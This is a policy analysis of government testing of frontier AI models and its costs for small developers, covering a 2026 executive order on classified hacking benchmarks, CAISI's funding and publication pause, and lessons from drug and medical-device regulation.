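President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It sets up a separate, voluntary system for testing how well models can hack, and puts national security agencies in charge. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, set out its terms for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The system works in four steps:

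1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. They also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that chooses to take part lets the government assess its model, and the director of the NSA decides whether the model is covered.
3. The government can then have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
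4. The government helps the developer decide which partners should get early access.

The 30 days come before this limited early release, so the public launch could be even later. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. NIST has only a consulting role in setting the benchmark. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

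These terms don't bar a small developer from volunteering a model. A start-up whose model specialised in computer security might welcome a free assessment by the NSA, which would be better than anything it could buy. But the order was written for a handful of large companies with very capable models. The Congressional Research Service noted that it relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have for technical work such as the benchmark. Theo Bearman, one of the experts whose comments Rosen and O'Brien collected, saw no apparent role for independent evaluators and doubted that government testers could keep up with new models on their own. An agency that was short of resources and struggling to keep up would probably give priority to the most capable models.

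The rules are also hard to find. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. A non-profit group, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This secrecy puts small developers at a disadvantage even if the tests are free, because they have to rely on what the government publishes, while a large laboratory can ask its contacts in Washington how the system works.

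### Did the government stop CAISI from publishing?

The administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports, according to several news organisations, but some still came out. The Wall Street Journal reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Transformer also reported that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and the Associated Press wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

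CAISI has published its assessment of GLM-5.2, which it completed in July, and NIST posted the joint report on Kimi K3 on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. Both models are Chinese. CAISI had reportedly begun to leave out findings on propaganda and censorship even from its reports on Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Secretary about this in a letter of 13 August. Most likely, the administration halted routine reports on American models and let CAISI release selected findings about Chinese ones.

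The pause matters to small developers because a relative assessment, the cheapest kind of test, needs published results for an older model. CAISI reported, for instance, that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. Anyone who builds on GLM-5.2 can now start from that finding for free. When CAISI tests a model and keeps the results secret, the public still pays for the expensive part of the work, but small developers don't benefit.

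In a 30 June letter, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that open findings help later researchers and the companies that build models and benchmarks (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He also supported the NSA's part in testing. The two positions are compatible because a government can keep its test questions secret and still publish scores.

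### What classification does to a testing service

A classified test of hacking ability has the advantages of any secret test and can also draw on what intelligence agencies know about how foreign governments attack. But classification creates several difficulties for a small developer that wants to use the test.

The developer may learn that its model did badly without learning why. It would need staff with security clearances to discuss the details, and clearances take a long time to get. Large laboratories can hire former officials who already have them. A ten-person start-up usually can't, and an open-source group with members in several countries has almost no chance. The America First Policy Institute describes the staff of American AI developers as mostly foreign nationals. Foreign nationals are generally not eligible for a US clearance.

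A classified threshold also makes planning difficult, because a developer can't tell during training whether its model is getting close. It would have to submit the finished model and wait. If the threshold were published, most small developers could run a rough check and find that they were far below it, which would save them and the government time.

Finally, the developer may be unable to show the result to the customers or investors who wanted it. The order provides for the government to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and according to Budd's letter, the NSA director decides when sharing is appropriate.

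These problems come mainly from keeping the results secret. A government could test a small developer's model on classified tasks and release one unclassified sentence saying that the model fell below the threshold or performed about as well as a named public model. That would be enough for most small developers. The Kimi K3 report came close to this. The testers used some private benchmarks as well as public ones and published their findings within a week. A model that exceeded the threshold would be harder to handle, because its developer would need to know what to fix.

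### How much money is coming

Several proposals would give CAISI more money. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would provide the most, at $100 million a year, roughly ten times the current appropriation. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the centre would evaluate models independently, check companies' safety claims, look for security weaknesses and oversee the licensed auditors. Cato expected the money to cover these costs comfortably. But the provisions would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. A small developer could not count on a testing service that might end so soon, and CAISI might find it harder to recruit staff for it.

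Those who wrote the draft have since tried to pass parts of it separately. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved Representative Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Some members wanted to add closer to $100 million in funding, but House rules capped the amount at $20 million, according to Transformer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with this sum CAISI could do what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

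The administration's request is higher than the House ceiling. According to Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, it asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. It also proposed cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million, so CAISI is a priority. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST asks for 34 more positions for all of its AI work, on top of the present 93. The money is meant for testing commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysing Chinese models and tracking the state of AI progress. Gates and Szakal do not list helping small developers among its purposes.

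The centre also needs stable management. In April the White House removed one director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics affect the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. A small developer with no political connections needs to know that its model will get the same test as everyone else's, and that the programme will still exist when it applies.

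### How many more developers could CAISI test?

If CAISI did the 40 evaluations over the two years to May 2026, it completed about 20 a year. Suppose that 12 of its staff spend their time on testing, and the rest on standards, policy and its other government work. At 45 working weeks a year, the 12 would supply 540 person-weeks, which gives a rough estimate of 27 person-weeks per evaluation, including time spent building tests. That is plausible given that CAISI spent three weeks on GLM-5.2, since a team of six would use 18 person-weeks in that time, excluding any work to build new tests.

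The five companies with agreements could easily use CAISI's entire present output of 20 evaluations a year. They would need that many if each released four important models or updates annually, and evaluations of Chinese models would add to the total.

Suppose that 100 small developers each asked for one test a year. This number is a guess, and the real one would depend heavily on the law. Few developers would ask for a test if the law exempted them and their customers did not care about testing. A legal threshold based on capability, however, could send hundreds to CAISI at once. Most would need only a light, automated test. UK AISI allows one to two weeks for that, so two people might spend a week and a half on each model, or 3 person-weeks. If one model in ten did well enough to cause concern, those models would go on to a full evaluation.

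| Requests in a year | Person-weeks | Full-time testers |
|---|---|---|
| Present load: 20 full evaluations | 540 | 12 |
| 100 small developers, full evaluation for each | 2,700 | 60 |
| 100 small developers, light test for each and full evaluation for ten | 570 | 13 |
| 500 small developers, light test for each and full evaluation for 50 | 2,850 | 63 |

CAISI could not take on 100 small developers with its present staff, because even the cheaper arrangement would double the testing load. It could do so with new money. Thirteen testers at the $350,000 each assumed earlier would cost about $4.6 million a year, and computing for the light tests would add about $640,000. The total, about $5.2 million, is less than a third of the $17 million increase the administration requested and a little over half the increase the House ceiling would allow.

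The share of models that need a full evaluation is the least certain figure. If it were three in ten, the work for 100 developers would rise to 1,110 person-weeks, or about 25 testers. Small developers' models will probably become more capable as training gets cheaper, so the share is likely to grow. Better automation of the light tests would save little by comparison, because full evaluations already take almost half of the testers' time.

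Hiring the testers may be harder than funding them. According to the America First Policy Institute, ordinary federal salaries are capped at $195,200 and total pay with bonuses at $250,600, while median pay for software engineers at AI companies is above $500,000. Thirteen testers would also fill more than a third of the 34 new positions that NIST has requested for all its AI work. CAISI would have to assign them to small developers while the White House, the intelligence agencies and five of the largest technology companies were asking for the same people.

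## What does drug regulation show?

American drug companies have had to run expensive trials since the 1960s. The requirement badly hurt small firms at first, but small firms now start most new drugs. The trials are still expensive, but patents make a successful drug so valuable that investors and large companies will pay for them. Public help has probably mattered less. Its simplest form, waiving the regulator's fee, saves a company only about 3% of the direct cost of a typical new drug.

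### What it costs to test a drug

A developer first studies a candidate drug in the laboratory and in animals. Phase 1 trials then check its safety and dose in a small group of people. Phase 2 and 3 trials use larger groups to find out whether it works, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the average cost of each stage in 2018 dollars, largely from contracts that companies had negotiated for real trials.

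| Stage | Patients per trial | Average cost | Average length | Candidates that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | None | $11.8 million | 31 months | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 51 | $7.1 million | 28 months | 60% |
| Phase 2 | 235 | $21.0 million | 34 months | 36% |
| Phase 3 | 630 | $89.3 million | 38 months | 66% |
| FDA review | None | $2.6 million | 16 months | 88% |
| Studies after approval | 708 | About $41 million | 37 months | Not applicable |

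These stages cost $172.7 million for a drug that never fails, and phase 3 accounts for just over half of that. But only one in eight drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market, so the industry tests eight candidates in phase 1, at $7.1 million each, for every drug it sells. Counting failures at every stage raises the average cost to $515.8 million. Adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere raises it to $879.3 million.

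A few drugs that were very expensive to develop pull these averages up. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 drugs approved in 2019. The median direct cost was $150 million, compared with a mean of $369 million. With failures and the cost of capital included, the median was $708 million.

For fiscal 2027, the FDA charges $4,600,753 to review an application that includes clinical data, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. That is about 3% of the median direct cost and less than 1% of the cost when failures and capital are included. Congress created the fees in 1992 so that the agency could hire more reviewers. In *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, the economists Danzon and Keuffel credit the fees with shortening reviews, which matters to a start-up that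 has to pay its staff while it waits.

Newcomers pay little of this money. Application fees supply only 20% of the revenue, according to the FDA's fiscal 2026 notice in the Federal Register. The other 80% comes from annual fees on drugs that companies already sell, and a company developing its first drug has none. Makers of generic drugs pay an annual fee that for 2027 is $192,729 for a small firm and ten times as much for a large one, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.

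### What happened to small firms after 1962

In 1962 Congress began to require proof that new drugs worked, not just that they were safe. According to a 1978 study that Danzon and Keuffel describe, American companies introduced 233 new drugs in the five years to 1961, 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. Some of the missing drugs may have been useless, and the law was meant to keep those off the market. But new drugs' share of sales fell about as steeply as their number, from 20% to 5.5%, which suggests that valuable drugs were lost too.

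Other things changed at the same time. Chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries, and the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, had made companies and doctors more cautious. The 1978 study therefore compared the United States with the United Kingdom, which had a strong drug industry but did not require proof that drugs worked until 1971. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell sixfold in the United States and threefold in the United Kingdom. If the American number would have fallen threefold anyway, as the British one did, the American rules cut it by a further half.

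Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, used the same British comparison to find out which firms bore the loss, measuring firm size by research spending. FDA rules caused "devastating reductions in research productivity" at smaller American firms. The largest firms' productivity fell only modestly, and they apparently gained overall because weaker competition increased their sales.

This strongly supports the entry-barrier objection. A rule that applied to every firm weakened small ones and enriched large ones, and the explanation does not require regulatory capture. However, the result depends on the comparison with Britain, which can correct for a worldwide shortage of discoveries but not for something that hurt small American firms in particular, such as a change in how investors treated them.

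Large firms still seem to test more cheaply. Mulcahy and colleagues compared the research spending of more than 260 listed companies with the number of patient-months in their trials, where a patient-month is one patient in a trial for one month. An extra patient-month cost the smallest fifth of firms $11,405 and the largest fifth $6,289, so the small firms paid 81% more. Some of that gap may come from the method, which spreads all of a firm's research spending over its trials, so a small firm that runs one trial but does a lot of laboratory research will look inefficient.

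The same study found that costs unrelated to the amount of testing came to less than $500,000 a year per firm. Small drug companies' main handicap today is therefore that they pay more for each unit of testing, not that they face the large fixed cost the entry-barrier objection describes. Shared trial sites and experienced staff could lower that price even without cash subsidies.

Researchers have also found that large firms get faster decisions from the FDA. Regulatory capture could explain this, but so could familiarity, since a reviewer who has handled twenty applications from one company knows what to expect from its next one.

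### How small companies came to start most new drugs

According to IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells health data, small companies originated 43.5% of the new drugs launched worldwide in 2005–2009 and 65% in 2020–2024. The later figure is 58% if drugs launched only in China are left out. The total number of new drugs more than doubled over the same period. "Small" here means spending up to about $200 million a year on research, so many of these companies are much richer than a university group that modifies AI models.

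Small companies can do this because they don't have to pay for the whole process. Taking a successful drug to the end of phase 2 costs about $40 million, less than half the price of phase 3 alone. Venture capital funds will provide that much. They expect most of their companies to fail and a few to repay the losses many times over. If the early trials go well, the company owns a patented drug with evidence that a larger firm can check.

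Suppose an approved drug would be worth $1 billion. At the start of phase 1 it has a 12.5% chance of approval, so its expected value before further costs is $125 million. By the start of phase 3 the chance is about 58% and the expected value about $580 million. A large firm can then afford to spend $89 million on phase 3 and still pay a large sum to the small firm that developed the drug. It can buy the small firm outright or license the drug, usually for an upfront payment, further payments as the drug passes each stage, and a share of sales. Large firms have historically bought late-stage drugs or their makers, according to Citeline's *More Small Biotechs Are Launching Drugs On Their Own*, though by 2020 small companies were launching 40% of new American drugs themselves.

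The drug industry's experience therefore counts against the objection's third premise, that high testing costs keep newcomers away. Many companies enter even though drug trials cost far more than any test of a frontier AI model. The industry's experience does less to answer the fourth premise, about competition, because established companies continue to dominate sales when they buy small firms' drugs. The figures also can't include drug companies that never formed.

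The arrangement also depends on investors' willingness to provide money. Biopharma funding fell by 20% in 2025, and companies raised $3 billion by listing on the stock market, the lowest amount in ten years, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma funding dropped 20% in 2025*. Total funding was still well above its pre-pandemic level. But a company that runs out of money halfway through a trial may have to sell its drug cheaply or abandon it.

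### Fee waivers and rewards for rare-disease drugs

The FDA can waive the application fee, on written request, for a small business submitting its first drug or where the fee would be a significant barrier to innovation. The waiver helps a start-up that has spent its last funding round on phase 3 trials, but it comes after the start-up has paid for the expensive part of development. Saving $4.6 million at the end of a ten-year project probably persuades few people to start one.

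The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offers much more. Fixed regulatory costs are hardest to recover on a drug with few patients, so the Act rewards companies for developing treatments for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. These companies get a tax credit for part of the cost of human trials, and the FDA will not approve a similar drug for the same disease for seven years. They may also get public research grants, and they pay no application fee unless the application also covers a common disease.

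Congress cut the tax credit from its original 50% to 25% in 2017. Using Sertkaya and colleagues' average cost of $117.4 million for human trials, a 25% credit is worth about $29 million, more than six times the application fee. Trials for rare diseases are often smaller, which would reduce the amount. A credit is less useful to a young company than a grant of the same size, because the company has no profits to tax while its trials are running.

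Orphan drugs multiplied after the Act. Before the Act, approvals of orphan drugs had grown at about the same rate as approvals of other drugs. Danzon and Keuffel report that by 1998 there were more than five times as many orphan drugs as in 1979, but fewer than twice as many other drugs. The FDA's main drug centre approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, and 25 of them had orphan status (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*).

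Not all of this growth came from the incentives. Danzon and Keuffel warn that some companies seek orphan status for a minor use of a drug that has a large market and that they would probably have developed anyway. The totals also don't show how much of the growth came from the credit and how much from the seven years of protection. The Act supports a type of product rather than a type of firm, so a large company can claim the same benefits as a start-up. The Act is therefore good evidence that money can lead to drugs that fixed costs would have prevented, but weaker evidence that money helps small firms compete.

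### Trial networks and the RECOVERY trial

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, according to *Clinical Trial Cost Transparency at the NIH*. Some of its money supports permanent trial networks. Its National Cancer Institute, for example, pays for groups of hospitals, statisticians and a central ethics review that many cancer trials share. Researchers at universities and hospitals propose most of the trials, and drug companies often supply the drugs.

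A small company whose drug enters a network trial doesn't have to recruit dozens of hospitals itself. But the networks choose trials for their medical importance, so a company can't plan on getting a place. It is also hard to tell how many small firms the networks have helped to enter the market. The clearest benefit is to patients, because the networks can compare treatments that no company would pay to compare.

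The UK's RECOVERY trial shows how much a shared design can save. Researchers at Oxford set it up in March 2020 to test treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. Public money paid for it, and hospitals across the National Health Service enrolled patients. A computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of several treatments. The patients on usual care alone served as the comparison group for all the treatments.

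Suppose five treatments each need 1,000 patients and a comparison group of 1,000. Five separate trials would require 10,000 patients, while one trial with a shared comparison group would require 6,000. Adding a sixth treatment takes 1,000 more patients instead of 2,000. The shared group has to include patients who joined at the same time as those on the new treatment, because ordinary care may improve over time. Sharing a comparison group also makes the results less independent, because if that group happens to do unusually badly, every treatment looks better than it is.

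Within about three months, RECOVERY showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and a fifth among those receiving oxygen. It also found that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were prescribing, did not save lives. The patent on dexamethasone had expired decades earlier, so no company had much reason to fund the trial. RECOVERY later tested large companies' patented drugs too, but it was designed to find treatments quickly and does not show whether shared testing helps small firms enter a market.

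### A free laboratory for nanomedicine

The Nanotechnology Characterization Laboratory is the closest of these programmes to public evaluation infrastructure. The US National Cancer Institute founded it in 2004 with the FDA and NIST. It tests cancer drugs and imaging agents that use extremely small particles, for which ordinary laboratory methods can give wrong results. Any American researcher can apply, whether from a university, company, non-profit or the government.

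Accepted applicants pay nothing for the main programme. The laboratory first checks a material for contamination and consistency. It then measures the material's physical and chemical properties, studies its effects on blood and cells, and sometimes tests it in animals. According to the Nanotechnology Characterization Laboratory's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), about 19% of projects don't get past the first check, and about 26% reach animal studies. Staff tell applicants whose material fails what to fix and encourage them to send a new batch. The laboratory also publishes 91 testing protocols and guides that anyone can download.

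Developers can use the results in applications to the FDA, and laboratory staff will attend their meetings with the agency to answer questions. Privo Technologies, for example, entered the programme in December 2023 with an injection for mouth cancer. The laboratory's work included a toxicology study in rats, and Privo announced the start of human trials in 2025. The maker of another drug, Fyarro, included the laboratory's data in its May 2021 application, and the FDA approved the drug that November as the first treatment for a rare cancer (Crist, Barenholz and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing Medical Applications of Cancer Nanotechnology*).

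Over two decades the laboratory has tested more than 600 concepts, and 24 of its collaborators have taken products into human trials. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have reached trials without its help. The laboratory requires applicants to show that their material already has some effect, so it starts with promising cases. It also serves large firms, and one recent applicant was the chemical company BASF, which wanted to study an ingredient used in many drugs.

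The laboratory covers only the first stage of testing, which costs $11.8 million on average, about 7% of the total. But a small company gets this help when it has the least money, and good results can attract investors for the later stages. This help is therefore more likely than a fee waiver to affect whether a project survives.

The laboratory's main drawbacks are its limited capacity and slow pace. It supported 30 projects in 2025 and takes applications twice a year. Projects take 0.8 to 2.5 years on average, depending on how much testing they involve. A drug company can accommodate that wait because drug development takes about a decade, but an AI developer would often have replaced its model before the results came back.

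### The proposal for publicly funded trials

Lewis, Reichman and So (2007), in *The Case for Public Funding and Public Oversight of Clinical Trials*, proposed that the government take charge of testing drugs, mainly because companies test their own products. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, gives one example of the danger. For one group of drugs, 37 of the 38 trials with positive results were published. Of the 36 with negative results, 22 were not published and 11 were published as though they had been positive.

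Under the proposal, a public agency would either run trials itself or award contracts to qualified testers with no ties to drug companies. It would cover all phases of human trials and publish all the results. The economic argument for the plan is that trial results are a public good. One doctor's use of them leaves no less for others, so private companies have too little reason to produce and share them. A single programme could also avoid duplicate trials and make results easier to compare.

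Lewis, Reichman and So wanted companies to keep paying a significant part of the cost so that they would not submit every weak candidate for free testing. The public share of the cost would rise with a drug's likely benefit. They suggested starting with government oversight of trials, then trying public funding on the most promising drugs and expanding it if it worked.

Requiring companies to pay a share of the cost would deter frivolous requests, but it would burden small firms more than large ones. A 30% share of an $89.3 million phase 3 programme would be about $27 million, which is trivial for a firm with $20 billion in sales but a whole funding round for a start-up. Basing the share on how promising the drug is would not fix this, because small firms' drugs are not always the most promising.

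Paying for the programme is another problem. Lewis, Reichman and So expected lower drug prices to offset its cost, since companies would no longer need to recover the cost of trials. But the government would have to fund trials years before it saw those savings, and it would need enough bargaining power to secure them. The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR 2008) published a plan that built on theirs and conceded that someone would have to pay.

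Some people also doubt that a government could test drugs efficiently. Baker, an economist at the same think tank, replies that it could hire private companies, as the Defense Department does for weapons, and require complete openness. Hiring companies answers the complaint about government laboratories, but the openness requirement would need enforcing. According to U4, numerous studies have found that public bodies, universities and charities are even less likely than drug companies to report their trial results. Public funding would remove a company's motive to hide a bad result, but it wouldn't give anyone a strong motive to publish it. CAISI has reportedly failed in a similar way, by pausing publication of its assessments of American models.

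### What carries over to AI

Patents are the biggest difference between drug trials and frontier AI tests. A company that pays for a successful drug trial gets years of protected sales, so investors will fund the trial in advance. The trial also shows that the drug works, which doctors and insurers want to know. A frontier test shows only that a model is unlikely to help cause a catastrophe. It may reassure some customers, but it gives the developer no exclusive rights, and a rival can offer a similar model within months. An AI start-up also can't expect a larger firm to pay more for its model after each test, as a drug start-up can after each trial. A small AI developer may therefore struggle with a testing bill that a small drug company could easily finance.

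The burden of testing also depends on how long a product stays on sale. A drug changes little after approval, so one set of trials can support many years of sales. Spread over ten years, an $89.3 million phase 3 programme costs about $740,000 a month. The firms in the earlier example spend $10 million a year testing two models, or about $830,000 a month. Testing a frontier model costs far less than testing a drug, but a developer that keeps replacing its models can pay as much for each month of sales.

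This makes some kinds of public help more useful for AI than others. Waiving a government fee would do little if AI developers still had to pay for the tests, as drug developers do. Sharing one comparison group across several models' uplift studies would save more, as sharing one across several treatments did in the RECOVERY trial. A free laboratory would also help, but only if it returned results in weeks.

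Generic drugs may be the best precedent for developers behind the frontier. Since 1984 the maker of a generic has not had to repeat the original safety and effectiveness trials. It must show that its product is chemically the same and acts the same way in the body. The FDA then relies on the original company's evidence, once a period of protection has passed. Generics' share of American prescriptions grew from 19% in 1984 to 80% in 2011, according to Danzon and Keuffel, although insurers and state laws also encouraged pharmacists to substitute them. A relative assessment of an AI model similarly relies on somebody else's earlier testing.

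The comparison is harder to make for AI. A chemist can show that two pills contain the same compound, but two models with the same benchmark scores may differ in their dangerous capabilities. The FDA also has the original company's trial data and the legal power to rely on it. A small AI developer usually has only what a larger one or a government institute chooses to publish.

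## What does medical device regulation show?

After the FDA eased its rules for a dozen types of medical device, far more new firms applied to sell them. This is strong evidence that testing requirements can keep newcomers out. The FDA's fees are a very small part of the barrier, because clinical trials and delays cost much more. Europe's experience since 2021 shows that a law can demand more testing than the available assessors can handle.

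### Three classes and two main routes

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk (Rogers 2025, *Regulating the Innovators*). The maker of a Class I device, such as ventilator tubing, generally only has to register its facility. Class II devices, such as soft contact lenses, pose a moderate risk and usually need a 510(k) clearance, for which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Class III covers high-risk devices, such as pacemakers, and most devices that are markedly new. These generally need premarket approval (PMA), which requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and works.

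Most devices take the easier route, 510(k) clearance, rather than premarket approval (PMA). *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010) reports that in 2009 the FDA cleared about 3,000 devices through 510(k) and approved 15 original PMA applications.

The fees differ as much as the routes do. These are the rates from October 2026 to September 2027, from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*:

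| Fee | Standard | Small business |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| Request to put a new kind of device in a lower class ("De Novo") | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| Yearly registration of a facility | $13,785 | $13,785, with a possible waiver for hardship after the first year |

A firm may qualify for the small-business rates if it and its affiliates have gross receipts below $100 million. If those receipts are below $30 million, it may also get a fee waiver for its first premarket application, according to Lachman Consultants' *FDA Announces FY2027 MDUFA Fees* (2026). So a start-up with one product may pay the FDA nothing to review it.

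Congress has to renew the fees by September 2027. The draft agreement would limit small-business waivers to American firms and charge overseas firms more, MedTech Dive reported. It would also let small American firms skip the registration fee without proving hardship, according to the FDA. Fee relief of this kind helps small American firms compete with large ones, but it also raises a barrier to small foreign firms.

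### How little the fee matters

*Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US* (Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues, 2022) puts the average cost of developing a complex Class III device at $54 million, in 2018 dollars. Design, prototypes, and bench and animal tests cost about $20 million. A first study in 42 patients costs $1.4 million, and the main trial, in 565 patients, costs $30.7 million. The remaining $1.9 million is the cost of seeking FDA approval.

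The current PMA fee is about 1.2% of that cost, and the small-business fee about 0.3%. Waiving the fee, as with the drug fee waivers, would hardly affect a firm's decision to develop a device.

Only 14% of devices that enter the first stage reach the market, which makes each success far more expensive. With failures and the cost of capital included, the average cost per successful device rises to $522 million, and the first stage accounts for 85% of it. These estimates are shaky because the first stage's cost, length and success rate all come from nine experts' opinions. The plausible range for the total is $205 million to $3.4 billion. If the estimates are roughly right, though, most of the expense comes from work done before any human trial begins, largely on devices that never reach the market.

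Makower and colleagues surveyed 204 firms, with a median of 33 employees, and got much higher figures. The firms reported average costs of $31 million for a 510(k) device and $94 million for a PMA device. They attributed $24 million and $75 million of those sums to stages that depended on the FDA or were related to it.

The survey's sample was weak. Two trade associations, one for device makers and one for venture capital, helped fund or support the survey and sent out the questionnaire. The response rate was only 31% among the device association's members and about 17% among the companies that the venture capital association's members might have reached. Makower and colleagues acknowledge that firms with complaints may have been more likely to respond, but add that some firms declined because they feared FDA retribution. Some of the survey's organisers had ties to the industry. PricewaterhouseCoopers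 checked the calculations but not the method.

The survey's PMA figure is $119 million in 2018 dollars, more than twice the later estimate of $54 million, though the two cover different sets of devices. "Related to the FDA" is also a loose category, since a careful company would run some of those trials even if no law required them. The ratio between the routes is probably more reliable than either total, because the same biases affect both routes. By these figures, a PMA device costs about three times as much as a 510(k) device, partly because PMA devices are more complex.

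### What happened when the FDA eased its rules

Researchers can't count the firms that a rule deters, so one alternative is to count the firms that enter the market after the rule is removed. The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower regulatory class once its risks are better understood. Rogers compared 12 device types that the agency moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative with similar types that it did not move. The two groups had followed the same trends for the ten years before the change.

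After the move, the number of first-time applicants rose by 600%, from a very low base of one new firm per decade for each type of device to about seven. Patents and new devices rose by at least 140%, and by more than 300% against some comparison groups. The gains went mainly to outsiders. Firms with the least experience of FDA reviews submitted about 850% more new devices, while the most experienced submitted about 50% more. The smallest firms also had the largest increase in patents.

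Large companies could have produced this pattern by setting up subsidiaries, so Rogers looked into 20 new makers of spinal implants that applied after a 2008 reclassification. Only one was a subsidiary, and larger firms bought only two of the 20 over the next 13 years.

This is better evidence for the objection's third premise, that testing costs keep newcomers away, than any industry survey. But it covers only twelve types of device, all established products, and some of the early applications were for devices already on sale in Europe. The reclassification also removed several burdens at once, including the heavier demands for clinical evidence and much of the delay, so the study can't show which of them had been keeping firms out.

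The second kind of move, from Class II to Class I, had smaller effects. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%. Prices of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32%, though Rogers could link only 15 device types to procedures.

Easier entry wouldn't be worthwhile if it harmed patients. For devices that moved from Class III to Class II, Rogers found no consistent, statistically significant change in serious injuries and deaths, but the preferred comparison suggested more hospitalisations. The study covered too few device types to rule out real harm. For devices that moved to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71%.

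Rogers attributes that fall to lawsuits. Makers of Class II devices could often defend themselves in court by pointing to their FDA clearance, and they lost that defence when the FDA stopped requiring clearance. Two other findings fit this explanation. Safety improved most at large firms, which can't escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones. And in 2015 the FDA deregulated a different group of devices, whose makers had already lost the defence, and safety did not change.

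The age of the technology mattered too. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II stops making serious events more common, relative to similar devices, once the type has been on the market for about 30 years. For moves from Class II to Class I, the estimate is 63 years. No type of frontier model has been in use for nearly that long. The closest equivalent is a model well behind the frontier, whose abilities many people have tested and used. Rogers's results therefore support lighter rules for such models, but provide little support for exempting a new and powerful model because its developer is small.

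### Why the first firm waits longest

Ariel Dora Stern, then at Harvard Business School, studied 847 premarket approvals (PMAs) across 249 types of device from 1977 to 2007. The first firm to seek approval for a new type waited 7.2 months longer on average than later firms, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reported that the first firm's wait was 34% longer than the second firm's. The extra wait also used up 16% to 21% of the time the first firm could expect to have no competitor, which implies that this time was about three to four years.

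In drug regulation, early entrants have the advantage. Stern, quoted in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, attributes this difference from devices to drugs being "a relatively homogeneous category of products" with decades of regulation behind them. Devices range from pacemakers to breast implants, and a trial design that suits one may be useless for another.

The delay seemed to come from uncertainty about evidence rather than from reviewers' difficulty in understanding new technology. Stern found that reviewers did not know how to judge the results of different kinds of studies, and companies did not know which data to collect. For nine types of device, the FDA later published guidance on what an application should contain and how it would assess one. Approval times for later entrants then fell by 6.1 months, or about 40%. Some of that fall might have happened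 anyway, since an agency tends to write guidance once it has learned how to evaluate a product.

For a start-up that spends $500,000 a month, saving 6.1 months is worth about $3 million, nearly five times the full PMA fee. The agency spends staff time on the guidance once, and every later applicant benefits.

Small firms were less likely to go first. The share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. Stern thinks the expected delay discourages small firms from going first. But large firms also have bigger research budgets, so they might go first more often under any rules.

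Frontier AI testing resembles device regulation more than drug regulation in this respect, because developers and evaluators still disagree about how much elicitation is enough and what score should cause concern. A seven-month delay would also hurt an AI developer more than a device maker, because competitors may release several better models in that time.

### Europe's shortage of assessors

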